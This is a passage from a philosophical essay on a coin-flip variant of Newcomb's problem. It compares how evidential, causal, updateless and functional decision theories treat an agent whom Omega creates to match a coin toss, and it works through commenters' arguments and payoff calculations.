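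Treutlein objects that an agent who rewrites herself is still a physical system. Something determined how she would rewrite her code, so the rewriting can correlate with events that are not copies of her procedure, such as a coin toss. If she ignores the correlation and two-boxes, she finds the box empty, as every other two-boxer does.

A defender of AlephNeil could say that nobody has to rewrite anything, because the clean slate is only a way of asking which code would be best to have. A programmer who could replace the agent's code after Omega had filled or not filled the box would earn the agent another $1,000 either way by installing a two-boxing program. But nobody in the coin flip case can do this. Omega wrote the code to match the coin, and under selection by choice it accounted for anything the agent would later do to her own code. An agent who would delete her inherited instructions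 and then two-box has a two-boxing design, which Omega builds only after tails.

AlephNeil's picture fits override better, since a hard-coded instruction is the kind of foreign code he has in mind. But if the agent could delete that instruction, Omega couldn't guarantee her act, and if she can't delete it, what she would have written in its place makes no difference.

### A proof that one-boxing pays

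A commenter on Treutlein's post argued that a self-interested UDT agent one-boxes. The argument uses a version of UDT in which the agent looks for proofs about what would follow from each act and picks the act with the highest proven payoff. She can reason from Omega's rule as follows.

1. If the coin fell tails, she two-boxes.
2. So if she one-boxes, the coin fell heads.
3. If the coin fell heads, the opaque box holds $1,000,000.
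4. So if she one-boxes, she gets $1,000,000.

A parallel proof shows that if she two-boxes, she gets $1,000. The commenter stressed that she only needs to prove that one-boxing implies a full box, not that the box is full or that she will one-box. This is an advantage, because if she could prove that she would two-box, she could also prove that one-boxing would pay nothing, which is the difficulty Schwarz raised for FDT.

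The proof works only if the coin and the act always match. If Omega errs even once in a million creations, step 1 is false and nothing certain follows from one-boxing. The agent then needs probabilities, and the proof doesn't settle whether she should use EDT's conditional probabilities or CDT's fixed ½.

The same method also advises against smoking in Schwarz's Smoking Lesion 2, which many people will dislike. Carriers of the gene always smoke in this problem, so an agent can prove that if she abstains, she is not a carrier. She can't prove anything as encouraging about smoking, so she gives it up, even though it is a harmless pleasure. Treutlein asked the commenter whether the agent could find such a proof in the ordinary smoking lesion. The commenter would give a definite answer only if someone restated the problem in terms of Omega and specified whether the agent was selfish. Treutlein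 replied that he had been trying to do this with the coin flip problem.

### Choices that settle whether the agent exists

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov gave a reason for one-boxing that does not rely on proof. He described a UDT agent as an abstract program that exists in no particular world. The program controls an event in a world when something there runs it or reasons accurately about it. It first identifies the events it controls, then chooses a strategy by comparing consequences, and then acts on that strategy.

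Normally the first stage is finished before the second begins. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the description of the case already specifies that the agent controls both her act and the prediction. Nesov argues that the coin flip case is unusual because the choice of strategy affects which events the process controls. Omega runs the process only in the world that fits the process's choice, so the agent is choosing which of two worlds to be in, and she gets more money in the heads world.

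Under selection by choice, suppose Omega has two designs, hers and a rival's, and the rival's always makes the opposite choice.

| Her policy | After heads | After tails | Her own money, judged before the toss | Average for whoever Omega creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Omega creates her, and she gets $1,000,000 | Omega creates the rival, who gets $1,000 | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| Two-boxing | Omega creates the rival, who gets $1,000,000 | Omega creates her, and she gets $1,000 | $500 | $500,500 |

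A UDT agent who exists gets $1,000,000 if she one-boxes and $1,000 if she two-boxes. Before the toss, the expected payoffs are half those amounts, because she has an even chance of never existing under either policy. The table assigns $0 to not existing, but any other value would change both expected payoffs by the same amount.

Unlike the proof, this argument still works when the match is imperfect. Suppose Omega builds the wrong design one time in a hundred. Before the toss, one-boxing is worth ½ × 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $495,000, and two-boxing is worth ½ × (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000) = $5,500. These are half of the $990,000 and $11,000 that EDT assigns to the two acts at the same error rate.

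The argument depends on the creation rule. Under override, Omega can create the same agent after either toss and force her choice, so her policy has no effect on whether she exists. Treutlein had already considered something close to Nesov's view for assignment by theory. He suggested that if UDT recommends one-boxing, Omega would never install it after tails, so no tails world would contain a UDT agent.

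Nesov also thinks that an agent who learns how the coin fell before she chooses should act as the coin dictates, because that policy allows Omega to create her in both worlds. Before the toss, the policy is worth ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500 to her, compared with $500,000 for one-boxing whatever she learns. The extra $500 comes from the $1,000 she gets in the tails world. The value of not existing does matter here, because if she valued it at more than $1,000, she would do better to one-box in both cases and let someone else exist in the tails world.

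Readers may feel that an agent's choice cannot determine whether she ever faces it. Participants in the discussion under *Coherent Care* disagree about this in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. An agent who would one-box even on seeing an empty box never sees one, so nobody can consistently put her in that position. One participant still finds the problem perfectly well defined. Another thinks it makes no sense, and finds the smoking lesion clearer because the correlation there is imperfect, so an agent with the lesion can sometimes resist the urge to smoke. By that standard, the coin flip case is clearer if Omega sometimes errs, and Nesov's reasoning still favours one-boxing in that version.

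### Self-interest and altruism

Both policies have the same figure in the last column of the table. An agent who cares equally about everyone Omega might create is therefore indifferent between them, as both Nesov and the commenter with the proof observed. One-boxing gives her design the million and the rival the thousand, while two-boxing does the reverse.

Treutlein had noticed the same thing in a version with many worlds. He supposes that a quantum device tosses the coin, so it lands heads in half of the resulting worlds and tails in the other half. Whatever an agent does, half of the created agents are rich, and her choice shows only which half she belongs to. An EDT agent who cares only about herself still one-boxes, since that is good news about her own world, but one who cares equally about all the created agents is indifferent.

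With a single world, EDT and UDT recommend different things to altruists. An EDT agent who wants the created agent to be rich, whoever that is, still one-boxes, because she knows Omega created her and can infer from one-boxing that the coin landed heads. A UDT agent with the same values evaluates her policy from before the toss, so she also counts the tails world that someone else would inhabit if she were a one-boxer. This makes her indifferent between the policies. The calculation agrees with the commenter's claim that the number of worlds should make no difference to UDT.

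Indifference is easily upset. Nesov and Treutlein both suggest that an altruist might prefer the money to go to an agent who reasons as she does, because a stranger with a different decision theory could use it less well. Let a dollar in the rival's hands be worth w dollars in her own. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by

½ × (1 − w) × ($1,000,000 − $1,000).

If the rival would waste one dollar in a hundred, w is 0.99 and one-boxing is better by $4,995. If the rival would spend the money better than she would, w is greater than 1 and she should two-box.

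An altruist has no such difficulty in Newcomb's problem. A policy of one-boxing fills boxes that would otherwise be empty, so a UDT agent adopts it whether she wants the money for herself or for everyone who faces the predictor. In the coin flip case, the policy fills no extra boxes, so on Nesov's argument UDT's reason for one-boxing depends on a preference about who receives a fixed sum. It also requires the agent to identify with her own procedure before anyone has built it, because before the toss no person yet exists whose interests she could serve. A follower of UDT who finds it unnatural to identify with the procedure in this way has no reason to one-box.

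### Wei Dai and the gene

Wei Dai applies the same method to Oesterheld's gene version and shows that the answer can depend on how Omega found the gene. Wei Dai imagines a UDT agent choosing between two mathematical possibilities. In one, UDT agents one-box, and the genes that go with two-boxing produce compulsions or other ways of deciding. In the other, UDT agents two-box, and the two-boxing genes also include the genes for UDT itself.

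In the first version, Omega picks a gene at random from the human genome and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box of everyone who lacks it. By chance, the gene it picks in the agent's world is correlated with two-boxing. Across all the worlds, UDT's choice doesn't change how many boxes are full or who has them. If a fraction f of UDT agents lack the chosen gene, they average f × $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 more by two-boxing, so Wei Dai thinks they should two-box. He thinks this is the version that matches the usual medical cases, in which one gene happens to affect both the behaviour and the illness.

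Suppose instead that Omega searches for the gene most common among two-boxers and uses that one. If Omega would pick the UDT agents' own gene when they two-box, one-boxing earns each of them $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, for the reason Treutlein reported. Wei Dai suspects that people are drawn to one-boxing in the gene case because they assume such a search. Oesterheld answered that a search was more or less what he had meant. He doubted that the random version was a Newcomb-like problem, since Omega would mostly be reading genes unconnected with anyone's choice.

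The coin flip case differs from both versions. As with the random gene, UDT's policy cannot change how many boxes are full, but here two-boxing brings in no additional thousands, because Omega keeps the share of two-boxers at one half. The policy does change who has the full boxes, as it does in the search, since under selection by choice a one-boxing UDT agent always finds the million. Wei Dai's argument for two-boxing therefore doesn't carry over. Treutlein meant the coin to remove the hidden dependence on the agent's reasoning, but under selection by choice that dependence returns through Omega's decision about whom to build.

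### Whether this is evidential decision theory again

If a UDT agent asks how likely Omega is to create her in each world given her policy, she appears to be using EDT's conditional probabilities, as Treutlein concluded in his reply to Nesov. He guessed that a version of UDT that considers these likelihoods would be equivalent to updateless EDT, at least in this case and possibly in all cases. He thought this would be a relief, because updateless EDT seemed easier to formalize.

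*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defines two forms of EDT, updateful and updateless. The EDT agents discussed so far are updateful, meaning that they use everything they know when they act. An updateless EDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to some prior, which is the set of probabilities she starts with before learning anything.

Updateful and updateless EDT can recommend different responses to blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an automated stock trader that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A truthful researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the trader perfectly. He demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or there is a scandal and the trader will refuse. On receiving the demand, an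 updateful EDT trader reasons that paying means no scandal and refusing means a scandal, so it pays. Updateless EDT compares policies instead. A policy of paying costs $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. A policy of refusing costs $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal, for an expected loss of $0.6 million, so updateless EDT refuses.

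The created agent receives no such message, so the two forms of EDT usually agree about the coin flip. For a self-interested agent who values not existing at $0, the value of a policy before the toss is the probability that Omega creates her if she has that policy, multiplied by the act's value under EDT. With two designs, that probability is one half for both policies, so the ranking stays the same.

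The agent's probability of being created need not be one half. Suppose Omega chooses at random among all suitable designs, and the agent's design would be one of 5,000 if it one-boxed but one of two if it two-boxed. Before the toss, a one-boxing policy is then worth ½ × 1/5,000 × $1,000,000 = $100, and a two-boxing policy is worth ½ × ½ × $1,000 = $250. Updateless EDT therefore recommends two-boxing, as does UDT on Nesov's argument. Updateful EDT recommends one-boxing, since the agent already knows that she exists. This supports Treutlein's guess that UDT matches updateless EDT, but it also means that UDT's support for ordinary EDT in the coin flip case depends partly on how many designs Omega happens to have.

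Updateless EDT isn't entirely easy to formalise either. Garrabrant (2017), in *conditioning on conditionals*, points out a problem for an updateless agent who chooses single acts instead of whole policies. The agent wants to condition on taking a certain act given her observations, without updating on those observations, and it is not obvious what that condition should look like. The problem doesn't arise in the original coin flip case, because she has observed nothing relevant, but it does arise in the version in which she hears how the coin fell.

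### The agent struck by gamma rays

Treutlein tested his suggestion on an example by Nate Soares. An agent chooses between a green box and a red one, and taking the green box is a sign that gamma rays have struck her. He reasoned that UDT agents who choose green seem to be "eliminated" from worlds without gamma rays, just as one-boxers are eliminated from tails worlds. A UDT agent who takes into account her chances of existing would then take the red box to avoid the world with the rays.

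Soares and Fallenstein use a similar example against EDT. Their agent is almost certain to take an inferior act and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. An agent that has been hit is damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. If the agent takes the best act, it has probably been hit, so EDT may rank the inferior act higher. They call this kind of correlation spurious because it comes from what might cause the agent to act rather than from what the act would achieve.

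Suppose the red box contains $50 and the green box $100. Suppose also that one agent in a million is struck and then needs $80 of repairs (all these figures are invented). If only struck agents take green, taking green is worth $20 and taking red $50. But this correlation exists only because undamaged agents take red. If their policy were to take green, nearly everyone who took green would be undamaged, and the policy would be worth almost exactly $100. An agent who compares policies should therefore choose green, unless something prevents undamaged agents from doing so.

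In the coin flip case, Omega removes one-boxing designs after tails by refusing to run them, whereas nothing removes an undamaged agent who takes the green box. Treutlein made his comparison on the condition that he had not overlooked a difference in principle, and added that he had to assume the elimination because he knew no further facts. He seems to have overlooked the difference between a rule that someone enforces and a regularity that the agents themselves maintain. This difference also bears on his question of why UDT wouldn't abstain in the smoking lesion if it one-boxes here. UDT would have the same reason to abstain only if a person with the lesion could not be running an abstaining procedure, which is not part of the usual story.

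### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni's essay links to Treutlein's post but does not work through the coin flip case. It discusses an agent who follows updateful EDT and also draws conclusions from her own existence. Critics say this combination recommends strange acts, including some chosen only because they would be good news about who or where one is. DiGiovanni compares these acts to EDT's answers in the smoking lesion and the blackmail case, and says there are precedents and good reasons for accepting such answers. Treutlein's defence of one-boxing is one such precedent.

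His reason in the blackmail case also applies to the coin. Once a perfect predictor's message has arrived, it is logically impossible to refuse and then find that there was no scandal, just as it is impossible for the created agent to two-box and find a full box. DiGiovanni says in the comments that he likes EDT partly because it gives no weight to impossible outcomes. He adds that an EDT agent can still commit to refusing the blackmailer if she has the chance to do so beforehand.

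The created agent has no such chance, since she does not exist before the toss. DiGiovanni argues that losses predicted from an earlier standpoint are irrelevant to someone who never occupied it. In the example with 5,000 one-boxing designs, he would presumably tell her to take the opaque box and ignore how unlikely Omega was to choose her design. Omega creates exactly one agent whichever way the coin falls, so all the rival rules he considers for reasoning from one's own existence give heads a probability of ½ until she takes her act into account.

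A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay questions how long agents would keep reasoning this way. Agents who could modify themselves would often have reason to become updateless and stop favouring their own interests merely because they were their own. Most later agents would then descend from agents who had made these changes, and one who inherited both would be indifferent in the coin flip case. DiGiovanni replies that no predecessor bound him in this way, so he may still update on what he knows. The created agent's position is less clear, because Omega decided how she would reason and may have made her updateless.

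## Whether the created agent has a choice

The calculations so far assume that the created agent has a decision to make, which Heighn denies. He argues that the coin has already settled everything a decision theory could advise her about, so no theory gets the case right or wrong. His argument is strong under override but much weaker under selection by choice, where the agent's own reasoning produces her act.

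### Heighn's argument

Heighn's argument has four steps.

1. To judge what a theory recommends in a problem, we ask which decision procedure it would be best for the agent to run.
2. In the coin flip case, the coin determines which procedure she runs.
3. So it makes no sense to ask which procedure she should run.
4. If that question makes no sense, the case cannot show that any theory is right or wrong.

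Heighn also points out that her choice is already fixed in the description of the case: Omega has made her a one-boxer after heads and a two-boxer after tails. On his account, an FDT agent can exist only after tails, because after heads Omega has changed her into something else. After tails she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Heighn thinks she has chosen correctly and that she misses out on the million because of the coin, not because of FDT.

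He accepts Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem, even though he grants that the agent's act there is also predetermined. He reasons that the predictor may have simulated the agent's decision procedure, so the contents of the opaque box depend on it. If running a one-boxing procedure gets the box filled, it makes sense to want to run one.

The second step is weaker than it seems. Genes, upbringing and reading determine which procedure a person uses in Newcomb's problem, and she can't switch when she sees the boxes. Heighn still thinks we can ask which procedure she would want to have. Likewise, the created agent can want to be the sort of agent that Omega builds after heads. But the created agent's procedure, unlike that of the person in Newcomb's problem, has no influence on the box. That influence is essential in FDT, but EDT evaluates an act only by what it would be evidence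 for, so a defender of EDT has no reason to accept influence as the test of a genuine decision.

Heighn also rejects Treutlein's simulation version, but this is harder to defend. In that version the contents of the box do depend on the agent's procedure, as in Newcomb's problem, so his only remaining objection is that a coin determined the procedure. But suppose a woman's parents tossed a coin at her birth to decide whether to raise her among one-boxers or two-boxers, and she grew up to choose as the people around her did. Years later a predictor simulates her and offers her the boxes. It would be odd if Newcomb's problem stopped being a decision problem for her when she heard about the toss. If it doesn't, the simulation version is a decision problem too, provided Omega gives the agent a procedure and lets it operate.

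### The reply from determinism

Treutlein expected readers to object that an agent has no choice if someone else wrote her source code. He replied that everyone is in this position, since physics determines what each of us will do. Knowing this doesn't help anyone decide. He thinks even an agent who knew her source code completely would have to treat her decision as uncertain while deliberating, because otherwise she could not compare what would follow from each act. She can assume she has a choice until she makes it, and she finds out what she was always going to do only after making it.

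Philosophers had a similar exchange about Newcomb's problem decades earlier. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes Don Locke, who held that once an infallible predictor has made its forecast, the chooser cannot act differently, just as the predictor cannot change the forecast. Treutlein's view is close to that of Bar-Hillel and Margalit, who agreed with Locke that free choice in such a case is an illusion but thought that one has to behave as if it were real.

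Treutlein's reply, which is about whether the agent can deliberate, works against the objection that determinism alone removes the agent's choice, since that objection would rule out every other decision problem too. It doesn't answer Heighn, who accepts that an AI always does what its source code dictates but disputes what depends on its decision.

Part of the reply still helps. Which procedure the agent should run is a question for her designer, who in this case has left it to a coin. The agent has to decide what to do. She knows that she is either a one-boxer or a two-boxer, but not which, so she has to work out the answer and can't get it from the description, as Heighn suggests she can.

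A commenter on Heighn's post objected that Omega's agents hardly count as agents, because they ignore whatever we tell them. We can normally imagine an agent asking us what to do and then doing it, even if she is deterministic, because our advice is one of the inputs that determine her act. The objection therefore goes beyond determinism. Another participant replied that Omega's creations could still be agents if Omega had given them a decision theory whose output matched the coin.

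To see who is right, suppose the transparent box held $2,000,000. Under override, the heads agent has a hard-coded instruction to take only the opaque box, so she would still leave the $2,000,000 behind. An agent who one-boxed because she followed EDT would compare $1,000,000 for one box with $2,000,000 for both, and take both. Omega guaranteed her act only for the original sums, so nothing in the case rules this out. Her one-boxing in the original case therefore depends on her reasons, even though the coin determined that she would be someone who acts on them. The commenter's objection applies only to the agent with the hard-coded instruction.

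### Whether every procedure can face the case

The commenter who brought up Bob, the committed one-boxer, was wary of any problem that agents with some decision procedures cannot face. Under selection by choice, Omega never creates Bob after tails. Whether this disqualifies the case depends on how strict a test we apply, and we should apply the same test to Newcomb's problem.

A strict test would require that an agent with any decision procedure could face either a full box or an empty one. Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor fails this test, because Bob never faces an empty box there either, and a committed two-boxer never faces a full one.

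A milder test would require only that we can pick any procedure and put it through the problem. Newcomb's problem passes this test for Bob. We pick him, the predictor forecasts that he will one-box, and he finds the million. The coin flip problem fails it, because half the time the coin lands tails and Omega creates someone else, so we see Bob only in the runs where the box was going to be full anyway. If we put him into every run, the coin would no longer match the act. He would average $500,000, and a committed two-boxer treated the same way would average $501,000.

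The two problems do differ in this way, but even the milder test excludes some procedures from Newcomb's problem. An infallible predictor cannot forecast a truly random choice. Craig notes that Nozick dealt with this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. An infallible forecast is also impossible if the agent can work out the forecast and then do the opposite. Another commenter on Heighn's post observed that forecasting what an arbitrary program will do requires solving the halting problem, which means having a general method for telling whether a program will ever finish. No ordinary computer can have such a method. Anyone who requires a problem to admit every possible procedure must therefore also reject the infallible version of Newcomb's problem.

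Allowing occasional errors helps both problems pass the strict test. If Omega builds the wrong design once in a hundred creations, Bob will sometimes exist after tails and open an empty box. But he will still find the million 99% of the time he exists, because Omega still decides whom to create. So the errors satisfy the strict test, but we still can't choose whom to test independently of the coin, which is what bothered the commenter. That is a good reason not to treat the case as a fair contest between procedures, but it doesn't give an agent who does exist a reason to stop deliberating.

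### Acts and attempts under override

Under override, we have to separate what the agent tries to do from what she does, because her reasoning controls only the attempt. Suppose that Omega gives her the same mind after either toss and changes only the instruction. What she tries to do is then no evidence about the coin, so EDT values each attempt at

½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500.

CDT assigns both attempts the same value because neither affects anything. CDT and EDT are therefore both indifferent between the attempts, as FDT was. EDT's usual values of $1,000,000 and $1,000 apply to the completed acts, and the agent's reasoning doesn't determine which act she completes. When she sees herself take only the opaque box, she learns that she has $1,000,000, but by then she has no decision left to make.

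Now suppose that the instruction fails once in a hundred creations, equally often after heads and after tails, and that her attempt then succeeds. Trying to one-box is worth

0.99 × $500,500 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $500,495,

and trying to two-box is worth

0.99 × $500,500 + 0.01 × $501,000 = $500,505.

EDT and CDT both recommend trying to take both boxes, by a margin of $10. If we apply EDT to completed acts instead of attempts, with the same beliefs about the coin, it recommends one-boxing. Suppose that half of all agents try to one-box. Then 99.5% of the agents who end up taking one box, whether or not they tried to, are heads agents. The expected value of one-boxing is therefore $995,000, and that of two-boxing is $6,000.

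Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considered a similar case in which the predictor has a perfect record because he is a hypnotist who makes each player's choice match what he has put in the box. *Newcomb's problem*, an encyclopaedia article that sets out Mackie's cases, explains that taking both boxes would be reasonable if the player could do it, but that her choice is not open to deliberation. In a variant where players occasionally break free of the hypnosis, two-boxing is the reasonable choice, though it is much harder to carry out when the money is in the box. The $10 margin is consistent with Mackie's answer.

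Under an override that never fails, deciding to one-box doesn't make one-boxing any more likely. The agent's deliberation controls only her attempt, so a decision theory can advise her only about the attempt. One might object that acts always depend on more than the agent's reasoning. Treutlein's commenters, for example, mentioned people who decide to work and then waste their time. We still count working as one of their options, though, because deciding to work makes it more likely that they will.

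### Which process is the agent

This answer assumes that the agent is the mind doing the reasoning and that the instruction is outside it. In 2017 Oesterheld asked the general question of how one could tell which physical processes in a world count as a given agent.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, there are two possible worlds, each containing a similar agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button creates one unit of value in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent in the second world also counts as you, you could be in either world. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected value of pressing is ½ × 1 − ½ × 50 = −24.5, and both EDT and CDT advise against it. If the second agent doesn't count as you, you can infer from your own existence that you are in the first world, and you should press. Oesterheld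 suspected that there is no objective fact about whether a physical process is running a particular algorithm, in which case there would be no objective answer to whether you should press.

The same question arises under override. If the agent is the whole creature, including its instruction, Omega makes one kind of agent after heads and another after tails. The completed act is then hers, and EDT recommends one-boxing because the act reveals which kind she is. If the agent is only the reasoning mind, Omega makes the same agent after either toss, and she controls an attempt that reveals nothing about the toss. The physical facts are the same under both descriptions.

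A practical reason to prefer the narrower description is that only the reasoning mind can take advice. An instruction that takes effect regardless of any argument cannot follow EDT or any other theory. Including it in the agent makes the act hers without giving her any more ability to choose it.

Oesterheld also described a variant of EDT meant to avoid the question. The agent pretends to be a non-physical copy of herself that exists in every possible world, and considers how the copy's decision correlates with events in the physical world. He was unsure what this variant would recommend in the coin flip case. The copy exists whether the coin lands heads or tails, so an agent who identifies with it cannot reason that a one-boxer would exist only after heads.

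### When reasoning produces the act

Under selection by choice, trying and acting come to the same thing, so EDT and CDT disagree again.

| Creation rule | Theory | Trying to one-box is worth | Trying to two-box is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override that never fails | EDT and CDT | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Override that fails once in 100 | EDT and CDT | $500,495 | $500,505 |
| Selection by choice, perfect match | EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
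| Selection by choice, perfect match | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Mackie considered a case closer to this one, in which the predictor relies on an infallible psychology. According to *Newcomb's problem*, he thought that the player's character would then fix her choice in advance, so a strategist's recommendation could not determine it and any solution would be moot. Applied to selection by choice, this argument leaves out that an agent's character includes the way she responds to recommendations. If Omega foresees that a certain argument will persuade her to one-box, and creates her after heads for that reason, the argument is still one of the causes of her act. Treutlein made the same point when he joked to an unpersuaded commenter that the commenter's resistance might show he was living in the tails world.

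The created agent does lack time to form her own character. Mackie also considered players who can form theirs before the prediction, and for them taking only the opaque box seems right. *Newcomb's problem* reports a related view from Simon Burgess, who divides the problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered its information, a player can influence the prediction by committing herself to one-boxing. Afterwards she should take both boxes. The coin fell before the created agent existed, so she has only the later stage. Unlike the unprepared players Burgess criticises, she never had a chance to prepare. His reasoning implies that she should two-box, which presupposes that she has a choice.

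The blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) argues that no version of these problems leaves room for a choice. According to the post, if whatever links the prediction to the act bypasses the agent's deliberation, she has nothing to decide. If her deliberation settles the act, she cannot know that the act will match the prediction unless she has evidence about which act she will perform.

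Override fits the first half of the dilemma. The second half is less convincing, because people often know that two things match without knowing what either is. If someone seals two copies of a letter in separate envelopes and tells a stranger that the contents are the same, the stranger can believe it without opening either. Omega tells the created agent that her act will match the coin, and its method of selecting minds explains why. Her deliberation gives her no reason to doubt this, since Omega selected her for how that deliberation would end.

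thiagovscoelho also reports an argument by José Luis Bermúdez (2018) that an agent faces a Newcomb problem only if she can see for herself that EDT and CDT conflict. She must therefore know her own probabilities and utilities, and know that she maximises expected utility. In the smoking lesion, this knowledge is all that the tickle defence needs. The created agent can know all this about herself and still not know how the coin fell. Heads agents and tails agents may differ only in the formula they use to maximise expected utility, EDT's or CDT's, so she would learn about the toss only by finding out which formula she was going to act on.

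### Jeffrey and Mackie on Newcomb problems in general

Heighn accepts Newcomb's problem and rejects the coin flip case, but some philosophers have rejected both kinds of problem. Mackie concluded that the paradoxical situation, as people intend it, "is of a kind that simply cannot occur". He considered different explanations for the predictor's accuracy. If the choice causes the money to be there, through a hidden trapdoor or backward causation, the player should one-box. If the past successes were luck, she should two-box. If a hypnotist controls her, she can't choose. The puzzle disappears once the explanation is specified. Separating the creation rules partly resolves the coin flip case in a similar way, but EDT and CDT still conflict under selection by choice.

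Richard Jeffrey, who founded EDT, once described Newcomb's problem as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. Slezak (2005) reports in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that late in life, by the time of *Subjective Probability* (2004), Jeffrey no longer considered it a genuine decision problem. He compared such problems to Escher's drawing of a staircase that seems to climb for ever but returns to where it began.

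*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006) traces Jeffrey's change of mind to the strength of the agent's evidence. She knows so much about how her acts correlate with states of the world that she can't see her choices as causing the outcomes, and so can't see herself as choosing freely. The coin flip case with a perfect match is an extreme example, since Omega has told the agent that her act and the coin always agree.

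On Jeffrey's view, the smoking lesion is no longer an objection to EDT, but Treutlein can no longer use the coin flip case to support EDT.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* rejects Jeffrey's conclusion and argues that an agent's beliefs about acts she can perform immediately are closely tied to what causes those acts. Making up her mind creates new evidence about what she will do, and this evidence can outweigh the correlations she already knew about. Deliberating agents are therefore "free to believe what they want about their own actions".

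Other philosophers, including Isaac Levi, have denied that an agent can assign probabilities to her options while she is choosing between them. One reason is that bets, a standard way of measuring confidence, can't measure her confidence in her own choice. Suppose we offer a CDT agent a free bet that pays $2,000 if she one-boxes. She preferred two-boxing by $1,000, and now she prefers one-boxing by $1,000. She will accept the bet and make sure she wins it, however unlikely she thought one-boxing was before the offer.

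If Levi is right, the created agent is not allowed to assign a probability to one-boxing. With a perfect match, one-boxing and heads always go together, so they must have the same probability. She therefore can't assign a probability to heads either, even though the coin is fair and has already landed. An onlooker can still say that the chance of heads was ½ and that the average payoff is $500,500, but the agent can't use those figures in her deliberation.

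Neither CDT's nor EDT's recommendation depends on how likely the agent is to choose each act. CDT recommends the same act at every probability of heads, and Omega's rule directly gives the conditional probabilities that EDT needs.

On the opposite view, the created agent is free to believe what she wants about her own act. If she also trusts Omega, she is then free to believe what she wants about a past coin toss. She could avoid this problem by becoming certain that she will one-box while staying at 50% for heads, but she would then have to believe there is a 50% chance that Omega has failed to match her to the coin. It may be reasonable for a smoker to think that her own decision outweighs a correlation found among other people, but the created agent has less justification for discounting Omega's rule, because the rule is about her.

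## Whether evidential decision theory's winnings count in its favour

Under selection by choice, the created agent's own reasoning produces her act, so we can ask whether she chose well. One-boxers all leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Treutlein counts this as a success for EDT, while his critics attribute the money to the coin flip. Philosophers have had much the same argument about Newcomb's problem since the 1970s, and several have looked for cases in which EDT's followers end up poorer.

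### The argument from success

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument takes its name from a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) quotes a 2012 version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, which runs roughly as follows.

1. On average, people who one-box get more money than people who two-box.
2. Anyone can see this in advance.
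3. One-boxing is therefore foreseeably the more profitable option.
4. So CDT tells everyone who faces the problem to take the foreseeably less profitable one.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Their premises hold even more firmly in the coin flip case, where the coin always matches the act.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects to any version of the argument that relies on average returns alone. The expected returns on one-boxing and two-boxing are the values that EDT assigns to those acts, so anyone who says that a rational agent maximises them has already assumed EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. EDT's followers end up richer than CDT's, and the proposed explanation is that EDT's advice is rational, so a causal decision theorist needs to offer a better one.

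David Lewis argued in 1981 that two-boxers end up poor because the irrational choice is "richly pre-rewarded" and the rational one is not. Wells reports that Lewis also looked for a case in which one-boxers would be the ones who end up poor, and concluded that none existed. If an evidential decision theorist were certain that an act would be richly pre-rewarded, EDT would recommend it, so she could never be in the two-boxer's position.

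Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the predictor rewards a forecast of one-boxing, whatever the person's reasons. Saying that it rewards people for being irrational therefore overstates Lewis's answer. Greene thinks causal decision theorists should accept that rational agents end up worse off in this problem. In the coin flip case, Omega doesn't reward a forecast either, since it fills the box whenever the coin lands heads.

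Isaacs and Levinstein explain the causal theorist's answer by imagining that people walk into different rooms. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers among people whose room contains only $1,000, and also among people whose room contains $1,001,000. One-boxers do better overall because they tend to walk into better rooms. If Omega errs once in a hundred creations, this answer carries over to the coin flip case, because two-boxers do better by $1,000 among both heads agents and tails agents. But if Omega never errs, neither room has both one-boxers and two-boxers to compare, so the causal theorist has to rely on combinations of coin and act that never occur.

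### Comparing by act and by theory

The claim that one-boxers are richer compares agents by their acts. The claim that EDT's followers are richer compares them by their theories, and it doesn't follow from the first claim. When the match is perfect, every heads agent gets $1,000,000 and every tails agent gets $1,000, whatever theory they hold. If h is the share of a theory's followers whom Omega creates after heads, those followers average

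h × $1,000,000 + (1 − h) × $1,000 = $1,000 + h × $999,000.

A theory's advice can therefore affect this average only by affecting h, and the creation rule determines whether it does.

| Creation rule | EDT followers average | CDT followers average |
|---|---|---|
| Override, with theories spread evenly across heads and tails | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Assignment by theory: EDT after heads, CDT after tails | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
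| CDT after heads and EDT after tails, with an override on both | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Selection by choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The second row assumes that the agents can't tell which theory they follow, since an EDT agent who could tell might two-box. In the third row, a heads agent concludes that she should two-box, but the hard-coded instruction makes her take one box, so CDT's followers become rich by failing to do what CDT recommends. Treutlein's description of the case allows any of these rules, so it doesn't settle which theory's followers are richest. The lead can be any size between these extremes. If Omega creates 60% of EDT's followers and 40% of CDT's after heads, EDT's followers win an average of 0.2 × $999,000 = $199,800 more than CDT's.

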